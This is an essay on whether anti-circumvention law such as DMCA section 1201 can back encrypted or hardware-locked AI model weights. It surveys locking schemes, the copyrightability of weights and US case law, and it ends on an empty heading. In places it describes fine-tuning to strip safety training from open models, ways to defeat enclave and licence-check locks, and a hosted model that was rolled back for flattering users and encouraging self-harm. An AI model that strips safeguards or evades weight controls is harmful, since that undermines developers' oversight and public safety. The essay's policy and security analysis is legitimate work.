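# Anti-circumvention law as legal backing for locked AI model weights

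## What locked weights are and what anti-circumvention law forbids

Anti-circumvention law forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted material, such as the encryption on a film disc, and supplying others with the tools to do so. Legislators began writing these rules in the late 1990s with films, music and software in mind. The rules now matter to AI because some developers and researchers want to distribute locked models that recipients can run without holding an unlocked copy. The law may not cover these locks, because the models may not be protected by copyright, and the threat of legal action may not deter anyone skilled enough to break them.

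### Why nobody can recall a published model

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does. A large language model has billions of them, stored in files that can be copied like any other. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. It distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" because most such releases leave out the training code and data.

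*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show the difference between hosting a model and releasing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but it had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

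A developer who hosts a model can watch for misuse, cut off an abuser or update the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses these powers over any copy that someone downloads. The new holder can remove the safety training, connect the model to other software and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned, meaning trained a little further, specifically to disable safeguards. Licence terms don't help much by themselves. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described them as "legal articulations only", with no physical barrier behind them once the model is available for download.

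Locked weights are meant to let people run a model on their own machines while its owner keeps some control. *OML* (2024), one such proposal, objects to closed services because the owner can filter a user's inputs or swap the model without asking, and the user can't check what the model is doing or keep data private.

Part of the demand is commercial, because banks and other regulated firms want strong models inside their own data centres. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic began to offer Claude models there in December 2026, but AWS operates the equipment. If a customer insists on controlling the machines, the developer has only a contract and no technical means of enforcing it. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, described AI labs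 under pressure to accept those terms.

The other motive is safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers of open-weight models to invest in built-in safeguards. One candidate it names is Deep-Lock, a method that might encrypt a model's parameters so that only someone with the key could modify the model. The paper describes such methods as early-stage and technically demanding. A firm that sells licences can tolerate some piracy, as software companies do, but a developer who locks a model because it could help someone build a weapon has largely failed once a single unlocked copy gets out.

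### Three kinds of lock

*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) gives a general definition of a weight release scheme. The developer uses a private key $sk$ to transform the original weights $W$ into $W' = \text{Release}(sk, W)$, and gives $W'$ to users. A user with a public key $pk$ then runs $\text{Run}'(pk, W', x)$ on an input $x$. The scheme is "correct" if the user gets the same results as the original weights would have produced. Correctness does not cover how hard it is for the user to recover $W$ from $W'$, which in practice depends largely on where the key is stored.

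In the simplest lock, the developer encrypts the weights file and gives the licensee a key, either as a string to type in or hidden inside the program that runs the model. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a lighter variant. The developer picks a small set $S$ of the model's $d$ parameters to which the model is especially sensitive and distorts them until the model is useless. The key is a list of pairs $(i, \theta_i)$ giving the correct value for each position $i$ in $S$, and anyone who enters these values restores the full model. An ordinary processor computes on decrypted numbers, so the licensee's machine holds the plain weights in memory whenever the model runs, and a licensee who controls the machine can copy them.

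An online licence check moves the key to a server run by the developer or an appointed custodian. The licensee's program contacts the server, which releases the key only while the licence is valid. The Weight Custody Manifest, a specification that the company OPAQUE published in September 2026, includes such a check. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique writes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the program must renew its authorisation at set intervals, and that if the authorisation lapses it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. This restores the developer's power to revoke access, at least from anyone who leaves the lock in place. But the program meant to wipe the key runs on the licensee's machine, and Siddique concedes that a change of state in the Python code doesn't prove that the memory is empty. Cruder versions store the weights in readable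 form and only check with the server whether the licence is valid, and a competent programmer can remove that check from the program.

The third approach allows decryption only inside particular hardware. Some recent processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can run a program in an isolated area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, that the machine's own operator cannot read. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that these chips use built-in keys to encrypt data leaving the processor. Those keys stay in the chip, while a server called a key broker holds the separate key to the weights until it has verified the chip. In OPAQUE's design, the licensee's program first requests a single-use challenge from the broker. The hardware returns an attestation, a signed statement that ties the challenge to a measurement of the running software and to a temporary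 transport key. If the broker verifies the signatures, certificates and measurement, it seals the decryption key so that only that running program can open it. The licensee owns the machine but should never see the key or the unencrypted weights.

Companies already sell something close to this. According to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, customers can run Gemini models on their own premises inside confidential virtual machines, but only on a hardware configuration that Google has certified. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) similarly proposes tying licensed weights to individual devices so that nobody can move them to another device. These protections slow models only slightly. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts the overhead on Nvidia's Hopper chips below 7% for most language-model queries, and near zero for larger models and longer texts.

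Security is the weaker point. *From Models to Services* lists side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing, among the long-known limits of enclaves. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is authorised or was extracted from the chip by an attacker, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on this class of hardware. OPAQUE reports running its exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel machines, but the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it tests the logic and not the hardware. Attestation proves which program is running, but Siddique warns that if the approved program has a function that exports the weights, that function still works. A capable attacker, meaning a person, company or state with the skill and resources to defeat a well-built lock, therefore has several ways to attack, and legal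 backing is supposed to make up for some of this weakness.

### The treaty behind the laws

The laws against breaking digital locks go back to the Copyright Treaty that member states of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted in Geneva on December 20, 1996. Under Article 11, each country's law must adequately protect effective digital locks and give authors a workable remedy when someone breaks one. The article covers only locks that authors use in connection with their rights under the treaty or the older Berne Convention, and that restrict acts "in respect of their works" that neither the author nor the law permits. A country can therefore meet this obligation by protecting only locks on copyrighted works, though Article 11 doesn't forbid broader protection. Article 2 excludes "mathematical concepts as such" from copyright, which is one reason to doubt that copyright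 covers model weights.

The European Community had also signed the treaty, and the Commission's proposal to approve it tied ratification to the adoption of the necessary changes in Community law (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(1998)249*, 1998). The 2001 Copyright Directive (2001/29/EC) made those changes. Its Article 6 requires member states to provide legal protection against circumvention and against trade in circumvention tools.

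### The three bans in section 1201

The United States acted earlier, in 1998, when Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The act added section 1201 to Title 17 of the US Code, the country's copyright statute. The section covers two kinds of lock, known generally as technical protection measures (TPMs). Access controls limit who can reach a work, and copy controls limit what people can do with it, for instance by preventing reproduction. The full text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, contains three bans.

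| Provision | Forbidden conduct | Type of lock |
|---|---|---|
| § 1201(a)(1)(A) | Circumventing the lock | Access control |
| § 1201(a)(2) | Trafficking in tools or services for circumvention | Access control |
| § 1201(b)(1) | Trafficking in tools or services for circumvention | Copy control |

Trafficking includes making, importing or giving away a tool as well as selling it, and it covers services and parts of tools. The tool must meet one of three tests: its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, it has little commercial purpose apart from circumvention, or the supplier knowingly markets it for circumvention.

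The table lists no ban on circumventing a copy control because Congress did not enact one. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026) explains that copying a work after circumventing such a control may already infringe copyright. This leaves little gap for films but could leave a large one for weights. If weights have no copyright, a person who defeats a pure copy control and copies them has neither violated section 1201 nor infringed copyright. A developer would therefore want a court to treat the lock as an access control. A lock can control both access and copying, and the Copyright Office gives DVD encryption as an example.

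Congress's definitions of the key terms seem to fit encrypted weights well. Decrypting or descrambling a work counts as circumvention, and so does any other way to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" a protective measure, if the person acts "without the authority of the copyright owner". A measure "effectively controls access to a work" if, "in the ordinary course of its operation", it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, "to gain access to the work". A lock can meet this definition even if it is easy to break. A decryption key is information, and an exchange with a licence server or a key broker looks like a process, so all three kinds of lock have a good claim to meet the technical part of the definition.

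Both provisions on access controls apply only to a measure that controls access to "a work protected under this title". The title is Title 17, so the lock has to guard something protected by copyright. It is doubtful that weights qualify, because a training process sets them and no human author writes them. The definitions also depend on whether the copyright owner gave authority. If weights have no copyright, then on a literal reading there is no owner whose authority could be missing. The ban on tools against copy controls has the same limit, since it concerns locks that protect "a right of a copyright owner under this title".

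Section 1201 has permanent exceptions for some reverse engineering to make programs work together, some good-faith encryption research, some security testing, and lawfully authorised US intelligence and law-enforcement work. Encryption researchers must have obtained their copy lawfully and tried in good faith to get permission first. Temporary exemptions come from the triennial rulemaking, in which the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's recommendation, lifts the ban on circumventing access controls for three years for particular classes of works. The tenth round opened in June 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the process cannot exempt anyone from the trafficking bans. A researcher with a temporary exemption may therefore still have no right to give others the tool used to break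 a lock.

### One leak among 1,000 licensees

Suppose a developer gives encrypted weights to 1,000 licensees. Each may run the model but has signed a contract not to remove the lock or pass on an unencrypted copy. One licensee recovers an unencrypted copy and posts it on a public website, where people who have never dealt with the developer download it.

If weights are a protected work, the licensee who decrypted them without permission has probably broken the first ban in the table. The trafficking bans don't obviously apply to posting the decrypted weights, since the file isn't a tool for breaking locks, unless the licensee also posts the key or the decryption program. Against the posting itself, the developer would have to rely on copyright in the weights or on the contract. The strangers who download the file signed no contract, and they haven't circumvented anything because the file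 has no lock.

The number of licensees matters as much as the quality of the lock. If each of 1,000 licensees independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. If fear of the law made each licensee ten times less likely to leak them, the chance would still be nearly 10%, and that assumes the law deters people able to break the lock as much as everyone else.

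## Whether model weights have copyright

Section 1201 covers only locks on copyrighted works, so a developer who sues someone for decrypting weights must first show that the weights are copyrighted. In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, considered whether to exempt some AI researchers from section 1201. She wrote in the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) that the copyrightability of generative AI models "has not been conclusively determined", and she left the question open because she could decide the request on other grounds. No court ruling or registration decision on weights has come to light since then, though one may exist, since a registration can easily go unnoticed. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, still only predicts that trained weights are "unlikely to be copyrightable".

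That prediction is probably right for a large model trained from scratch, but slightly less certain for a small fine-tune. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 70 billion weights on text scraped from the web and filtered by software. The developer's staff then write 1,000 model answers by hand and fine-tune the model on them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a much smaller set of numbers and adds it to the existing weights. The finished model has weights $W + \Delta W$, where $W$ is the base weights and $\Delta W$, called an adapter, holds whatever the model learned from the 1,000 answers. The arguments for copyright differ in strength between $W$ and $\Delta W$.

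### Who writes the numbers

US copyright protects "original works of authorship" fixed in a tangible medium. A file on a disk is fixed, so the difficulty is authorship.

In the leading case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied in 2019 to register an image produced by a system he had built, the Creativity Machine, naming the machine as sole author and himself as owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a district court and the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia both upheld the refusal. In the appeals court's decision, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Millett (2025) held that every copyrighted work needs a human author "in the first instance". The Copyright Act of 1976 doesn't define "author", so she relied on its other provisions. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and a transfer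 needs the owner's signature. Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools. The Copyright Office had also formally required a human author since 1973, and Millett inferred that Congress adopted that reading in the 1976 Act.

On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The ruling therefore stands, but the justices can still take up human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

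*Thaler* does not settle whether weights have copyright. An AI company would name its engineers, not its training algorithm, as the author and claim ownership as their employer, which the Act allows. Thaler eventually made a similar claim, that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but the court refused to consider it because he had not raised it before the Copyright Office. Millett also stressed that people can hold copyright in works they make with AI, so long as the author is the person who "created, operated, or used" it. According to *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the case, the requirement of a human author will have little practical effect. The open question for weights is how much a human has to contribute.

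The training procedure shows how little of the final file any person decides. It starts from random weights. At each step a program measures how badly the model predicts a batch of text $X$, works out how the error would change with each weight, and adjusts them all slightly. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, write the step as

$$W \leftarrow W - \frac{\alpha}{|X|}\,\nabla_W L(X, W)$$

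where $L$ is the loss, a measure of the error, $|X|$ is the size of the batch, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustment. Engineers choose the data, the loss, the learning rate and the design of the network. The arithmetic does everything else. If the engineers start again from different random values, the same human choices will lead to a different 70 billion numbers.

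The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) covers the output of AI systems, not the models themselves, but it sets out how much control the Office expects an author to have. It relies on *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a Supreme Court case about a commissioned sculpture, which defined the author as the person who turns an idea into a fixed, tangible expression. Commissioning the sculpture and giving detailed suggestions was not enough. The Office treats prompts much like those suggestions and concludes that, with current technology, they don't by themselves give a user enough control to be the output's author.

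Repeated attempts don't strengthen a claim to copyright. In a passage that the National Law Review quotes, the Copyright Office compares repeatedly revising a prompt to "re-rolling" the dice, because the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over any of them. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the best one is in a similar position. The cost of training doesn't count either, since the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that labour without originality earns no copyright.

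Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, an intellectual property scholar at Stanford, apply this reasoning to weights in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They argue that choosing data and training methods resembles instructing a commissioned artist, and that developers are at least as remote from the individual numbers as a user who writes a prompt is from the resulting picture. They also welcome the consequences, because they want legislatures, not companies' private terms, to decide which uses of AI to restrict. Their argument about authorship doesn't depend on that preference, and it is the strongest objection to copyright in weights.

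### Weights as a method of operation

Even a human author gets no copyright in the way something works. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Henderson and Lemley argue that weights probably fall under this exclusion, since they are in effect the procedure a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. An individual weight matters only because multiplying by it helps to produce the output, not because of anything it expresses.

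This argument can't rule out copyright on its own, because every computer program is functional and programs do have copyright. The Copyright Act defines a program as a set of "statements or instructions" that a computer uses to bring about a result, and Henderson and Lemley themselves describe weights as a series of instructions. Courts separate the parts of a program that copyright can protect from those it can't. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), an appeals court denied protection to the elements that are "necessarily incidental" to a program's function. Copyright can still protect the programmer's choice among the many ways of writing code for the same job.

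Weights also have many alternatives, since a second training run usually produces different numbers that work about as well, but no person chose between them. The functionality objection therefore raises the authorship problem again, because a court that sets aside what the weights do has trouble finding any human expression in what is left.

The software cases may help developers in one respect. Most of the defendants who won on functionality had copied only part of a program, such as its interface, and written the rest themselves, whereas someone who breaks a lock and posts the weights copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley accept that a court might see a difference there, but they respond that copying a whole file infringes copyright only if the file contains something copyright can protect.

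### What a developer could argue

A developer's best precedent for claiming copyright in model weights may be *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884). The defendant argued that photographs were the product of a machine and so had no author. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and draperies, and drawn out the expression he wanted. He counted as the author even though he did not decide how each point on the plate would darken. A developer can similarly argue that engineers should count as authors because they decide what a model learns from, what counts as an error and what kind of behaviour to encourage, even though a computer does the arithmetic.

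Some of those decisions are creative. But a photographer's choices are visible in the photograph, while a developer's choices appear only when someone runs the model, perhaps as a tone of voice or a political slant. The developer is therefore claiming copyright in how the model behaves, which is close to claiming a method of operation. The claim is even weaker for the base model, because predicting the next word is a standard objective and software did most of the filtering.

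A court could take a more generous view of indirect control than the Copyright Office does. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that people who instruct an AI in enough detail for its output to reflect their original conception should count as authors. In *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun*, a Chinese court protected an AI-generated image because the plaintiff's prompts had determined some of its details, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). If prompts can be enough, a carefully designed training process might be too. But the professors had in mind outputs such as images, which a person can picture beforehand and check against that conception, and no engineer has such a conception of the weights in a 70-billion-parameter model.

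Another argument compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. People can't readily read object code, yet an appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copying it infringes copyright. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* raises the comparison in reply to the objection that weights are numerical values and not text in a programming language. The comparison answers that objection, but it is a weaker answer to the objection that nobody wrote the weights, because object code is usually a translation of source code that a programmer wrote.

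*Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a case the Copyright Office relied on in its 2025 report, helps explain how compiling code differs from training a model. Andrien had a printer rescale and relabel a collection of maps under his specific direction, and the court held that Andrien was the author. People remain the authors of their expression when someone else puts it into final form, provided that work is "rote or mechanical transcription". Compiling source code fits that description. Training is just as mechanical, but the base model's engineers have written no text for it to transcribe.

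Developers could instead claim the weights as a compilation. Copyright can protect an original selection or arrangement of material, even if the person who selected it owns none of it. The Supreme Court's test in *Feist* is lenient, but the telephone directory in that case failed it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that web-scale training sets would pass. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and filter it automatically. Taking everything available is hardly a creative selection. They think copyright would cover, at most, deliberate, individual filtering decisions.

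The weights are distinct from the training dataset, even if the developer chose that dataset creatively. Meta's Llama 3 70B, the example that Franceschelli and colleagues use, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At 17 bits per token, that text takes up about 230 times as much space as the model's 70 billion weights at 16 bits each. The weights file doesn't list the chosen documents or keep them in any order. Some training examples shape the model considerably and others leave almost no trace, so a court would struggle to find the developer's selection in the weights.

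Franceschelli and colleagues use the same compression to argue that weights are a copy of the training data or, more likely, a derivative work (a new work based on an older one, such as a translation). This would bring weights within copyright law, but it would mostly benefit other people, since developers don't own most of the text they train on. The maker of a derivative work also gets copyright only if the work has some originality of its own, and Franceschelli and colleagues leave open whether choosing data, algorithms and parameters is enough.

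American courts would probably be less receptive to the theory than the paper, which concentrates on EU law. They ask whether a derivative work is substantially similar to the original, and Henderson and Lemley expect that a model will rarely be similar enough, except to works it has memorised. AI companies also have a practical reason not to make the argument, because authors suing them over training data are already making it.

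The safest copyright in a model release is in the software that runs the weights, which people have traditionally written themselves. This copyright is of limited value to a developer because users can switch to one of the many other programs that load the common weight formats. If a developer deliberately adopts an incompatible format, Henderson and Lemley expect users to reverse-engineer it and write their own software, and read the Supreme Court's decision in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) as making that fair use. Copyright in a program also doesn't extend to the data file it reads.

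### The 1,000 hand-written answers

The adapter avoids several of these problems. The answers have human authors, the developer's staff, and the company owns the copyright as their employer. The choice of which questions to cover, and how, could also give the company a compilation copyright in the whole set. Franceschelli and colleagues think specialised fine-tuning sets are more likely to qualify as collective works than the huge collections used to train base models.

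The same kind of arithmetic turns the answers into $\Delta W$, and none of the writers could have predicted the resulting numbers. When human-made material goes into an AI system, the Copyright Office asks whether people can still perceive the human work in the output. If an artist gives a drawing to an image generator and the drawing is recognisable in the result, the artist keeps the copyright in that part. But nobody can recognise an answer about tax law in $\Delta W$, which is a matrix of decimals. If the finished model repeats some answers word for word, the developer would have a good claim over those passages. But copyright doesn't protect style, so it covers only the dataset if the model has just picked up how the writers write.

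Experts differ somewhat on how far this reasoning goes. Franceschelli and colleagues expect human authorship of fine-tuned weights to vary from case to case. Henderson and Lemley are more doubtful. They discuss models that researchers fine-tuned to express particular political views, using datasets gathered for the purpose, and find the human role no more direct than in prompting. But those researchers collected their data, so the example doesn't quite match a case in which staff wrote every line of the training data.

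A developer who edits weights directly has a slightly different claim, because a person chooses the change. Researchers can now alter some specific behaviours this way. The Copyright Office recognises creative modifications of AI-generated material, one of three kinds of human contribution listed in the law firm Perkins Coie's summary of the Office's 2025 report. But adjusting weights to correct a model's behaviour usually means solving a technical problem, so section 102(b) is again an obstacle. The Office also treats only the modifications as protected, not the underlying material.

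That limit matters just as much for the adapter. If a court recognised copyright in $\Delta W$, the copyright would cover only what the developer's staff had added. It would not change the copyright status of $W$, which holds most of the model's abilities. If the 1,000 answers taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, the part of the model with the best claim to copyright would be the part that a malicious user most wants to remove.

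### The British rule for works without an author

In the United Kingdom, a developer may be able to claim copyright in model weights even if no human authored them. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 applies to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats the person "by whom the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work are undertaken" as the author, and protection lasts 50 years from creation. A company that assembles the data, pays for the computing and starts the training run seems to fit that description.

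The provision's history also supports applying it to weights. When Parliament debated it, the minister responsible, Lord Young, said the aim was to let people invest in artificial intelligence with confidence. According to the UK government, the provision was meant to cover weather maps, the output of expert systems (an early form of AI) and statistical data, which weights resemble more than they resemble Thaler's picture.

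A developer would still face two difficulties. First, the weights would have to count as one of the four kinds of work, most plausibly as a computer program, which British law treats as a literary work. That again raises the question of whether numbers set by training are a program. Second, the work must be original, and since 1988 the test for originality has come to require an author's own intellectual creation, showing creative choices and a "personal touch". It's hard to see how a work with no human author could meet that test.

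The government acknowledges the contradiction. It thinks a court is unlikely to decide that section 9(3) can never apply, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. But no case law establishes what would count as an original work without a human author. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar provisions, and their courts have hardly tested them either.

The British provision may be removed before anyone finds out. In its March 2026 report, the government said it had found little sign that anyone uses the provision and proposed removing it unless evidence of its value emerges. Of those who answered the relevant questions in the government's online survey, 78% opposed keeping the protection. OpenAI told the government that removal wouldn't affect the company, because it claims no copyright in its models' outputs.

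The consultation was about outputs, and the report's chapter on computer-generated works doesn't discuss weights. Parliament could therefore abolish the clearest statutory basis for copyright in weights without having considered them. The sui generis database right would remain as a possible alternative. For now, section 9(3) is still law. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) read the March report as making no concrete policy decisions, and expected the government to gather more information on computer-generated works before making any.

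## How US courts treat locks on material without copyright

American courts have decided several cases in which a company used section 1201 to control something that copyright doesn't cover, the best known involving garage doors, printer cartridges and a computer game. The judges disagreed about whether breaking a lock violates section 1201 only if it leads to copyright infringement, but they all required a copyrighted work behind the lock. A developer whose weights aren't copyrighted would therefore need the locked package to contain something else that is.

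### Garage doors and printer cartridges

Chamberlain Group made garage door openers that responded to a constantly changing signal. Skylink sold a universal remote that opened the doors without that signal. According to Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Addresses Controversial Issue in DMCA*, the remote did this by triggering the opener's resynchronisation process. Chamberlain sued under the ban on trafficking in tools that defeat access controls. It argued that the opener contained copyrighted software, that the changing signal controlled access to the software, and that Skylink was selling a way round that control.

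In August 2004 the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mostly hears patent cases, ruled for Skylink. The judges held that section 1201 gave copyright owners new grounds to sue but no new property right. In a passage quoted in Patently-O's *Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Technologies* (2004), they required a "reasonable relationship" between the circumvention and a use that the Copyright Act lets the owner control. Skylink's customers only wanted to open their own garages, which does not infringe copyright. In *Federal Circuit on the DMCA*, the law professor Orin Kerr quoted the court's admission that this "rule of reason" might create some uncertainty.

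The Sixth Circuit decided the printer case two months later. Lexmark sold discounted toner cartridges to customers who agreed to use them once and send them back. A chip on the cartridge exchanged a code with the printer, which would not work if the code was wrong. Static Control Components sold a chip that supplied the right code, so that other companies could refill the cartridges. Lexmark argued that the exchange controlled access to two copyrighted programs, one in the printer that ran functions such as the motor and paper feed, and one on the cartridge that estimated how much toner was left.

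Both claims failed on appeal. Everyone agreed that the printer program had copyright, but Lexmark had not encrypted it, and anyone who bought a printer could read the code from its memory. In *Lexmark International v. Static Control Components*, Judge Sutton (2004) compared the exchange of codes to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front. This reasoning is a problem for the crudest locks on weights, which leave the file readable and only make the software check for a licence, but not for proper encryption.

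Lexmark had also argued that a lock controls access to a program if it stops people running it. Sutton accepted this for films and video games, because running the code on a disc produces copyrighted pictures and sound, whereas running the printer program only moved paper. A language model falls somewhere between the two, since it produces text, but the text is new and may have no human author. A developer who relies on a lock against *running* the model would therefore struggle to identify the copyrighted expression that the lock keeps from the user.

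The cartridge program took up only 37 or 55 bytes, depending on the printer. On the evidence so far, the majority thought it had no copyright, partly because the printer would reject a cartridge if a competitor changed any of those bytes, which made the program work like a password. Sutton left the final decision to the lower court, but he added that if the program was not a protected work, section 1201 "necessarily would not protect it". Judge Merritt, who agreed with the result, made the same point unconditionally. Sutton also cited the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, who had told a Copyright Office hearing for the triennial rulemaking that section 1201(a) doesn't cover locks on things like printer cartridges and garage doors, because they aren't works protected by copyright.

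In June 2005, the Supreme Court declined to hear Lexmark's appeal (Myser, 2005, *Supreme Court Wont Hear Lexmark Appeal*).

### A right to stop people breaking locks

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, took a view much more favourable to owners of locks. Michael Donnelly had written Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft. Blizzard, which made the game, responded with Warden, software that looked for such programs on a player's computer and cut off anyone running one. Donnelly's company, MDY, changed Glider so that Warden would usually miss it. By September 2008 MDY had sold about 120,000 licences and taken in $3.5 million.

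Players who used Glider were breaking their contract with Blizzard but not infringing copyright, because Glider didn't alter or copy the game's software. Under the Federal Circuit's rule, the lack of infringement would probably have ended the section 1201 claim. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, Judge Callahan (2010) nevertheless held MDY liable for trafficking in a tool that defeated an access control.

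Callahan's main argument came from the wording of the statute. The ban on tools for breaking copy controls refers to "a right of a copyright owner", which means the rights to reproduce, distribute, adapt, perform and display a work. The two provisions on access controls refer only to a protected work. Congress also gave decryption as an example of circumvention, although decrypting a film to watch it infringes none of those rights. And it set up the triennial rulemaking to exempt people who want to make lawful uses of works, which would have been pointless if lawful uses were never covered. Callahan concluded that Congress had created a separate right to stop people breaking access controls, whether or not they go on to infringe.

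On Callahan's account of *Chamberlain*, the Federal Circuit judges feared that such a right would let companies use locks to forbid fair use and monopolise the market for spare parts. They thought it absurd that someone who disabled a burglar alarm might violate section 1201 because there were books in the house. They also pointed to section 1201(c)(1), under which nothing in the section affects existing rights and defences, including fair use. Callahan thought these worries were overstated and, in any case, a matter for Congress.

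Her reading fits the text better. The burglar alarm is still a good objection, and it comes up again below because some ways of bringing weights within section 1201 resemble it. Other courts have been reluctant to choose. The Fifth Circuit adopted the Federal Circuit's approach in a 2010 opinion, then withdrew that opinion and decided the case on another ground.

The separate right Callahan recognized still depends on copyright, because she read "work protected under this title" to mean copyrighted works. Under her test, a plaintiff suing the supplier of a tool must prove that the defendant (1) traffics in (2) a technology (3) that is designed or marketed for, or has little other commercial use than, (4) circumventing a measure (5) that effectively controls access (6) to a copyrighted work. She applied the last two elements separately to each part of the game. Blizzard lost on the game's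 code and on its individual images and sounds, because players already had them on their hard drives. Warden did control access to the game as players experience it live, which is copyrighted as an audiovisual work, so Blizzard won on that part.

The disagreement between the courts matters when a package contains copyrighted material but the attacker wants something else in it. If nothing in the package is copyrighted, the developer loses in every court. If the weights are copyrighted and someone unlocks them to post a copy, the disagreement makes little difference, because posting them would infringe.

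### A locked edition of Shakespeare

Two years before *Chamberlain*, a federal court in California considered locks on works whose copyright has expired. Prosecutors had charged the software company Elcomsoft with selling a program that removed the restrictions from Adobe e-books. Elcomsoft asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing among other things that section 1201 lets publishers take old books out of the public domain by locking them.

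In *United States v. Elcom Ltd*, Judge Whyte (2002) disagreed that locking a public-domain text gives the publisher rights in it. He wrote that a publisher who printed Shakespeare's plays on paper that was hard to photocopy would make that book harder to copy but gain no rights in the plays. Similarly, the publisher of a locked e-book controls one electronic copy, and everyone else remains free to use the text. If that is unfair, he thought, Congress could forbid such locks or readers could refuse to buy the books.

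Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that people's rights in a public-domain work aren't much use if the tools they need to reach it are illegal, according to InternetNews' *Judge Rejects Challenge To eBook Case*. Whyte answered that this argument assumed the locked version was the only one available. Shakespeare's plays are available in unlocked versions, but locked weights wouldn't be until somebody leaked them, so his reassurance doesn't apply very well to weights. His legal point still applies, so a developer who locks uncopyrighted weights gains physical control over the copies it hands out but no right in the numbers themselves.

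A program that breaks a lock on uncopyrighted weights could still be an illegal tool if other companies use the same commercial lock for copyrighted software. Elcomsoft's program removed restrictions from e-books generally, and Whyte read section 1201(b) as a ban on all tools designed to defeat copy restrictions, including tools that people want for lawful copying. Section 1203 lets "any person injured by a violation" sue, so a developer whose weights leaked through such a program might try. This theory is untested. It works only against the supplier of the tool, and it wouldn't apply to a lock built for one developer's weights.

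*Elcom* also bears on whether Congress could add model weights to section 1201. Whyte accepted that Congress's power to create copyrights has limits, and cited *Feist* for the rule that Congress can't use that power to grant exclusive rights in unoriginal writings. The government relied instead on Congress's very broad power to regulate commerce. The question was whether Congress could use its commerce power to avoid a limit on its copyright power.

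The judge borrowed a test from *United States v. Moghadam*, in which an appeals court had upheld a law against bootleg concert recordings. Under that test, Congress may use its commerce power to pass a law unless the law is "irreconcilably inconsistent" with the limits on copyright. The judge held that Section 1201 met this test, partly because it helps protect copyrights and partly because it gives nobody rights in public-domain works.

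A new ban on breaking locks around weights could rely only on the second of those reasons. It would probably have a decent chance of surviving in court if it punished breaking the lock and left unlocked copies alone. If Congress also tried to stop everyone else from copying the weights, which is what developers would most want after a leak, the law would start to look like copyright in unoriginal material. *Moghadam* would offer less support there, because the court stressed that a live performance is original.

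### A lock around a small copyright

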